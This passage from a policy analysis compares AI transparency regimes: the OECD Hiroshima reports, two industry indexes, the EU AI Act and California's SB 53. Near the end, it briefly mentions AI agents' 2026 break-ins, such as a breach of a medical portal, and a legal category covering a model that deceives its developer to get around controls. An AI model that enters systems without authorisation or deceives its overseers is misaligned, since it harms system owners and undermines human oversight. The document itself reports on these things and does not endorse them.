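The Tokyo researchers themselves ended up arguing against simple rankings. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people judged by a measure will work on the measure and neglect what it was meant to capture. If a ranking gave points for detail, for example, companies would write longer reports, but not necessarily more informative ones. The researchers would rather treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts", and want any evaluation to consider a company's industry and culture.

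Many of the people at the meeting worked for companies that would have been ranked, so their opposition is not surprising. They may also oppose only some kinds of ranking. In the July slides, companies object to ranking "without considering business model differences". Ranking a preparatory school against OpenAI would make little sense, but this objection does not rule out comparing OpenAI with Google and Anthropic.

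Opponents of ranking fear that it would punish candid companies, and sceptics fear that unchecked reports already do. They could both be right, because a ranking of unverified claims would reward the companies that made the boldest ones. It would make more sense to verify a few facts first and rank companies on those, if at all. Outside groups already score some of the same developers on other evidence, and buyers can apply their own criteria without an official ranking.

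### Would the proposed remedies help?

Bogen and colleagues want reporters to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined. A made-up example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose a buyer believes that 60% of suppliers properly isolate their test systems. Of those that do, 95% tick the box for it, but so do 80% of those that don't, perhaps because they misjudge their own security. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a supplier which ticks the box has proper isolation is:

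(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 0.64

The tick raises the buyer's confidence only from 60% to 64%. If an auditor had to confirm the answer, and only 10% of suppliers with poor isolation could pass the audit, the buyer's confidence would rise to about 93%.

Reporters would have to give the audit's scope and the auditor's name, because a certificate for a company's management system gives little information about a particular model, and an auditor paid by the company may be lenient. Ema and colleagues would prefer to keep audits outside HAIP, but this proposal is compatible with theirs, because reporters would only disclose audits done elsewhere. A firm of ten people should be able to report without embarrassment that it has had no audit.

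It would be much easier for each organisation to state at the start whom it is mainly writing for, as Ema and colleagues propose. Bogen and colleagues add that reports could have a plain summary for general readers and a technical annex for experts. The annex is the more useful suggestion. Naming the audience would explain some of the variation between reports and save readers time, but it would not add any missing facts, and a company could name "the general public" as its audience to justify leaving out its test results.

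Filters on the OECD's website would mainly help developers and researchers, who want to look at many similar organisations at once. An insurer that has already chosen two suppliers to compare doesn't need them. A patient reader can still sort the 60 reports by hand in an afternoon, but filters will become more useful as the collection grows.

Giving companies credit for their reports in public procurement would be the strongest incentive to report. Suppliers would put more effort into their reports if a better one could win them a contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector".

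Giving companies points for their reports is also the easiest remedy to get wrong. If a government gave points merely for having a report, a company could earn them by having a chatbot draft the 39 answers. Companies based in countries that the OECD's rules exclude could not earn the points unless the government accepted equivalent answers from them directly.

A government could avoid most of this by giving credit for particular answers and making them terms of the contract. For example, a supplier might earn points for promising to report any breach within 72 hours, and would owe the government compensation if it took two months.

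## How scored and legally required disclosure differ from the Hiroshima reports

Companies write their own Hiroshima reports, and nobody grades them. Some outside groups set their own questions and score AI developers on the answers, including those that would rather not take part. The European Union and California require certain developers to disclose information and can fine those that do not. Both approaches yield facts about OpenAI and Anthropic that are missing from their 2025 Hiroshima reports. But both cover few companies, and regulators keep much of what they receive confidential.

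### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that companies can build other products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of such models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Each indicator has a question, notes on what a company must disclose to earn the point, and an example of a good answer. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model itself (including its risks), and 36 cover its use after release.

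The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven did. They used an AI agent to help gather public information on six others, including Anthropic. Two people then scored every answer separately, agreeing on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settling the rest by discussion. The scoring seems fairly reliable, since two people awarding points at random at the initial average rate of about 31% would agree only about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

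Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the score and reasoning for each of OpenAI's answers about its o3 model. Indicator 50 concerns outside organisations that tested the model before release. To earn the point, a company normally has to:

- name the organisations
- give the terms of the work, such as who controls publication of the results
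- disclose any payments between them.

As evidence, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes, and described what they tested. This evidence scored zero because OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the testing or any payments. A similar list of testers was among the better answers in its Hiroshima report. The stricter standard is sensible, since an outside test is much less useful if the company can suppress the result.

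The indicator also gives the point to a company that discloses that no outsider tested its model, so such a company would have scored higher on it than OpenAI, which had five groups of testers. The index measures how open a company is about its practices, so a company could score well by disclosing bad ones.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 (66), while Midjourney and xAI scored lowest with 14 each. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine had stayed the same. Individual answers are better evidence that some companies had become less open. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025.

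Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies disclosed risk thresholds, five named the outside parties that assess risk for them, and only four both evaluated risks before release and published the results upon release. To get counts like these from the first Hiroshima reports, readers must decide for themselves what qualifies as an answer.

The OECD could easily copy two features of the index. The researchers urged companies to answer inside the report instead of pointing to other documents, and supplied a sample answer for each indicator. Wan and colleagues say the samples made answers more standardised. IBM, for instance, listed its model's test scores for seven kinds of harm, such as 0.81 for leaking personal information (higher is better). Participants in the OECD's 2024 pilot had asked for examples.

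A fixed list of indicators also makes refusals visible. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30. Anthropic wrote that the information was proprietary for 27. In a Hiroshima report, a company can answer a question with a vague statement or a link, and readers may not notice that it has withheld something.

### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

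The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine developers. It groups 37 indicators into six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

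The experts judge both whether a company discloses a practice and whether the practice is good, so a developer cannot earn a good grade by admitting that it does no testing. But the experts may weigh the indicators within a domain however they like, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can read the evidence on OpenAI's risk assessment but can't work out exactly why it earned a C+.

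No company received an overall grade above C+. Reviewers complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, that almost no company has a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that several had weakened earlier promises to pause development. OpenAI also disclosed in the survey that outside testing of a model finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Its 2025 Hiroshima report covers both internal use and outside testing but does not give their order.

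The index includes the Hiroshima process as an indicator, but records only which companies took part. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having made a "Substantive Submission", although Anthropic's 2025 report consisted mostly of links. It marks the three Chinese companies, none of which has reported, as not based in a G7 country. The OECD does not limit reporting to G7 countries, and organisations from Korea, India and Romania have reported.

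### How far the two indexes agree

Eight companies appear in both indexes. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba in the first column follow from their combined average of 29 and the number of indicators on which they differ.

| Company | Transparency Index, out of 100 (2025) | Safety Index, out of 4.3 (2026) | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | Both rounds |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | Both rounds |
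| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | Both rounds |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | None |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | None |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | None |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | None |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | None |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from −1 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, it is:

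1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

The two indexes agree fairly closely given their different aims, though eight companies are a small sample. DeepSeek accounts for half of the total of 18. It discloses a good deal about how it builds its models, which helps it in the first index, but it has no published safety framework, which hurts it in the second.

The three companies with Hiroshima reports take the top three places in both indexes. Companies that are already open have more reason to volunteer, so these rankings don't show that reporting made them more open.

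Among those three, the Hiroshima reports are a poor guide to index scores. Anthropic's 2025 report was by far the thinnest, yet Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in both indexes. Wan and colleagues found only two indicators, on bug bounties and deleting users' data, where OpenAI disclosed enough and Anthropic did not.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A year later, it became possible to fine developers for breaking them, by up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

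Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral and xAI have never submitted a Hiroshima report, but they have accepted more demanding commitments in Europe.

The safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk. Signatories must write a safety framework and a report on each such model and send them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

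- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health.

The company then has to send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Its reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the model's part in the events and the root cause. None of the five large developers' 2025 Hiroshima reports included all of this information for any incident.

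The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code encourages them to consider releasing more. Wan and colleagues point out that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers apart from a summary of the data used to train each model.

### What California requires

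California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any significant changes. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why.

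Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, with a general deadline of 72 hours.

California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though a public lawsuit might deter it more than the fine. The Office of Emergency Services keeps individual incident reports confidential, but from 2027 it must publish an annual summary without company names.

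The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. This could apply to what a developer tells the OECD. California might therefore fine a developer whose Hiroshima report falsely described safeguards against biological weapons, while the OECD cannot impose such a fine.

These laws already seem to have changed what companies write down. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. The 2026 edition describes one, which Anthropic wrote to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework provides for an "AI Incident Commander", a response team and reports to the authorities within the legal deadlines. Anthropic may have had similar internal procedures before, but they were not public.

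Hersey noted that companies in the first round of Hiroshima reports emphasised that EU legislation influences how they govern AI. Some of the practices they presented as voluntary may partly be preparation for legal duties.

### The designs side by side

| | Hiroshima reports | Transparency Index | Safety Index | EU Act and Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Volunteers from eligible countries | 13 selected developers, willing or not | Nine selected developers, willing or not | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Developers above a computing limit |
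| Common measures | Shared questions, with tick-boxes since 2026 | 100 one-point indicators | 37 indicators without fixed weights | Incident deadlines and required contents | Incident deadlines and required contents |
| Checking | Eligibility, completeness and links | Two scorers compare answers with public evidence | Experts review public evidence and survey answers | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Attorney general can sue |
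| Penalty | Removal from the list | Low score | Low grade | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| What the public sees | Every answer | Answers, scores and reasons | Grades and most of the evidence | Mostly summaries | Frameworks and model reports, but not individual incidents |

No system in the table is best on every measure. The two legal systems have the strongest penalties, but the public cannot read incident reports filed in California, while it can read every answer in a Hiroshima report. The indexes make it easiest to compare companies, but companies do not have to provide any information for them.

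### What each route reveals about OpenAI

OpenAI describes its rules for telling outsiders about an incident differently depending on who asks. In its April 2025 Hiroshima report, the company gave no deadline and wrote only that it shares information "when appropriate" or when the law requires it.

A few months later, OpenAI gave the Transparency Index a much more definite answer. It wrote that it publishes a full analysis of the cause of any material security incident within five business days of recovery. This earned the point for indicator 80, on security incidents. But the evidence Stanford CRFM lists for the five-day deadline is a notice on OpenAI's status page about one incident in June 2025. A promise about one incident is weak support for a general policy, and the scorers were probably too generous. OpenAI disclosed no reporting procedure for indicator 81, on people misusing the model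 to cause harm, and scored zero.

The Future of Life Institute obtained the most direct answer. Its 2026 entry on whether OpenAI has committed to notifying governments, which is based on OpenAI's own survey response, begins "No policy" and adds that there is no written requirement to notify any external body. This is a little puzzling, since the California law was already in force and OpenAI had published a framework on its legal duties in May. OpenAI may have understood the question to be about voluntary commitments. If so, its answer is consistent with what it told the OECD in 2025, though readers could easily have taken "when appropriate" to mean that a written rule existed.

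The legal deadlines apply to OpenAI regardless of how it answers a survey, but the public might not learn whether it met them. If OpenAI reported one of its agents' 2026 break-ins to the AI Office or to California, neither would normally publish the report.

Some of those incidents may not have met the Californian definition at all. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
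- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which apparently did little direct harm, would probably have to fit the last of these. The incident rules in California and the EU also do not require a developer to tell a system's owner that the developer's AI has entered it, although data breach laws may. A better Hiroshima question could fill this gap.

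### Weaknesses of scores and legal duties

The indexes depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose enough. In the Transparency Index, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that left the work to the researchers. Wan and colleagues think this is mainly because the companies could disclose facts that no outsider would have found, but companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive.

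Whoever scores disclosures has to decide how much each fact matters. In the Transparency Index, disclosing the water used to train a model earns one point, the same as disclosing risk thresholds, so a buyer worried about security could reasonably ignore the total and look only at the relevant indicators. The Safety Index gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence. A company could disagree with that statement and still test its models carefully.

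Demanding questions may also drive companies away, as opponents of ranking told the OECD. Fourteen companies submitted reports to the Transparency Index in 2024 but only seven in 2025, after the researchers made several indicators stricter. The stricter indicators may not be the main reason, since one company said its team was too busy and another said this kind of transparency does not suit firms that sell to businesses. The researchers could still score Anthropic and Mistral after the two companies stopped submitting reports, but the OECD has no way of doing this.

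Laws with penalties have a different weakness, which is that they can encourage vague promises. California can punish large developers for breaking their safety frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks themselves. A company takes much less legal risk by promising "appropriate" safeguards than by promising to stop training at a precise test score. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision-makers. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting some of the thresholds themselves, but they would struggle to keep them up to date.

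The computing-power thresholds also exclude most companies. A hospital that uses a chatbot badly will never come near 10^26 operations, and a developer that trains a dangerous model more efficiently might not either.

### Lessons from emissions and mine safety

Governments have tried both voluntary and compulsory disclosure in other fields for decades, and some of the results are well measured. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy opened a voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions, which let companies report on selected projects instead of their total emissions. Kim and Lyon (*Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, 2011) compared what electric utilities reported to the register with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas emissions fell among utilities that did not take part. Joining the register had no significant effect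 on how much carbon a company emitted per unit of electricity.

Like the utilities, the developers who filed the first Hiroshima reports could choose what to cover, and nobody checked the substance of their reports. Researchers could expose the utilities because they had independent figures for emissions, but there is no such record of how often AI systems cause harm.

Compulsory reporting on a common measure has had better results. From 2013 the United Kingdom required listed companies incorporated there to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the change in these companies' emissions with that at other European companies over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a general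 fall in demand. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

Disclosure can affect behaviour even when the facts are already public. Since 2010, mine owners registered with the US financial regulator have had to include safety records in their financial reports, although those records were already on a government website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines not covered by the rule. Safety citations at the covered mines fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, while productivity fell by a little under 1%.

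This is mildly encouraging for the Hiroshima process. Much of what companies tell the OECD is also available elsewhere, but putting it in front of a new audience could still matter. However, the mine owners had to publish specific facts, such as citations and deaths, in documents that investors already read. The Hiroshima process does not require facts this specific, and its reports are not documents that investors already read.

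Neither the British nor the American study proves that compulsory AI reporting would work as well, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, while two AI incidents can be very different. The closest equivalents in AI would be simple quantities that outsiders could sometimes check, such as the number of days between discovering a breach and telling the victim.

### What the Hiroshima reports add

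For the largest developers, the Hiroshima reports now add rather little. Someone studying Anthropic would do better to start with its published safety framework and the two indexes' evidence sheets. The main exception is Microsoft, which wrote the longest of the early Hiroshima reports but declined to take part in the 2025 Transparency Index and is not in the Safety Index. Cohere also declined to submit a report to the Transparency Index, then joined the second Hiroshima round.

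The case for the Hiroshima process is much stronger for organisations that the indexes and laws do not cover. The process has reports from 44 organisations, compared with 13 companies in one index and nine in the other. Neither index would grade the Paris metro operator or a Korean school, and the Californian law and the safety chapter of the EU's Code would not apply to them. These organisations can describe how they supervise AI that someone else built, which developers usually cannot.

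The Hiroshima framework also gives organisations in countries with few binding AI rules a common reporting form. Japan's AI Act, for example, relies on cooperation instead of fines. A small Japanese company that wants to show foreign customers how it manages AI has no Californian filing to give them. Its Hiroshima report would be unverified, but without it the customers would have only the company's marketing.
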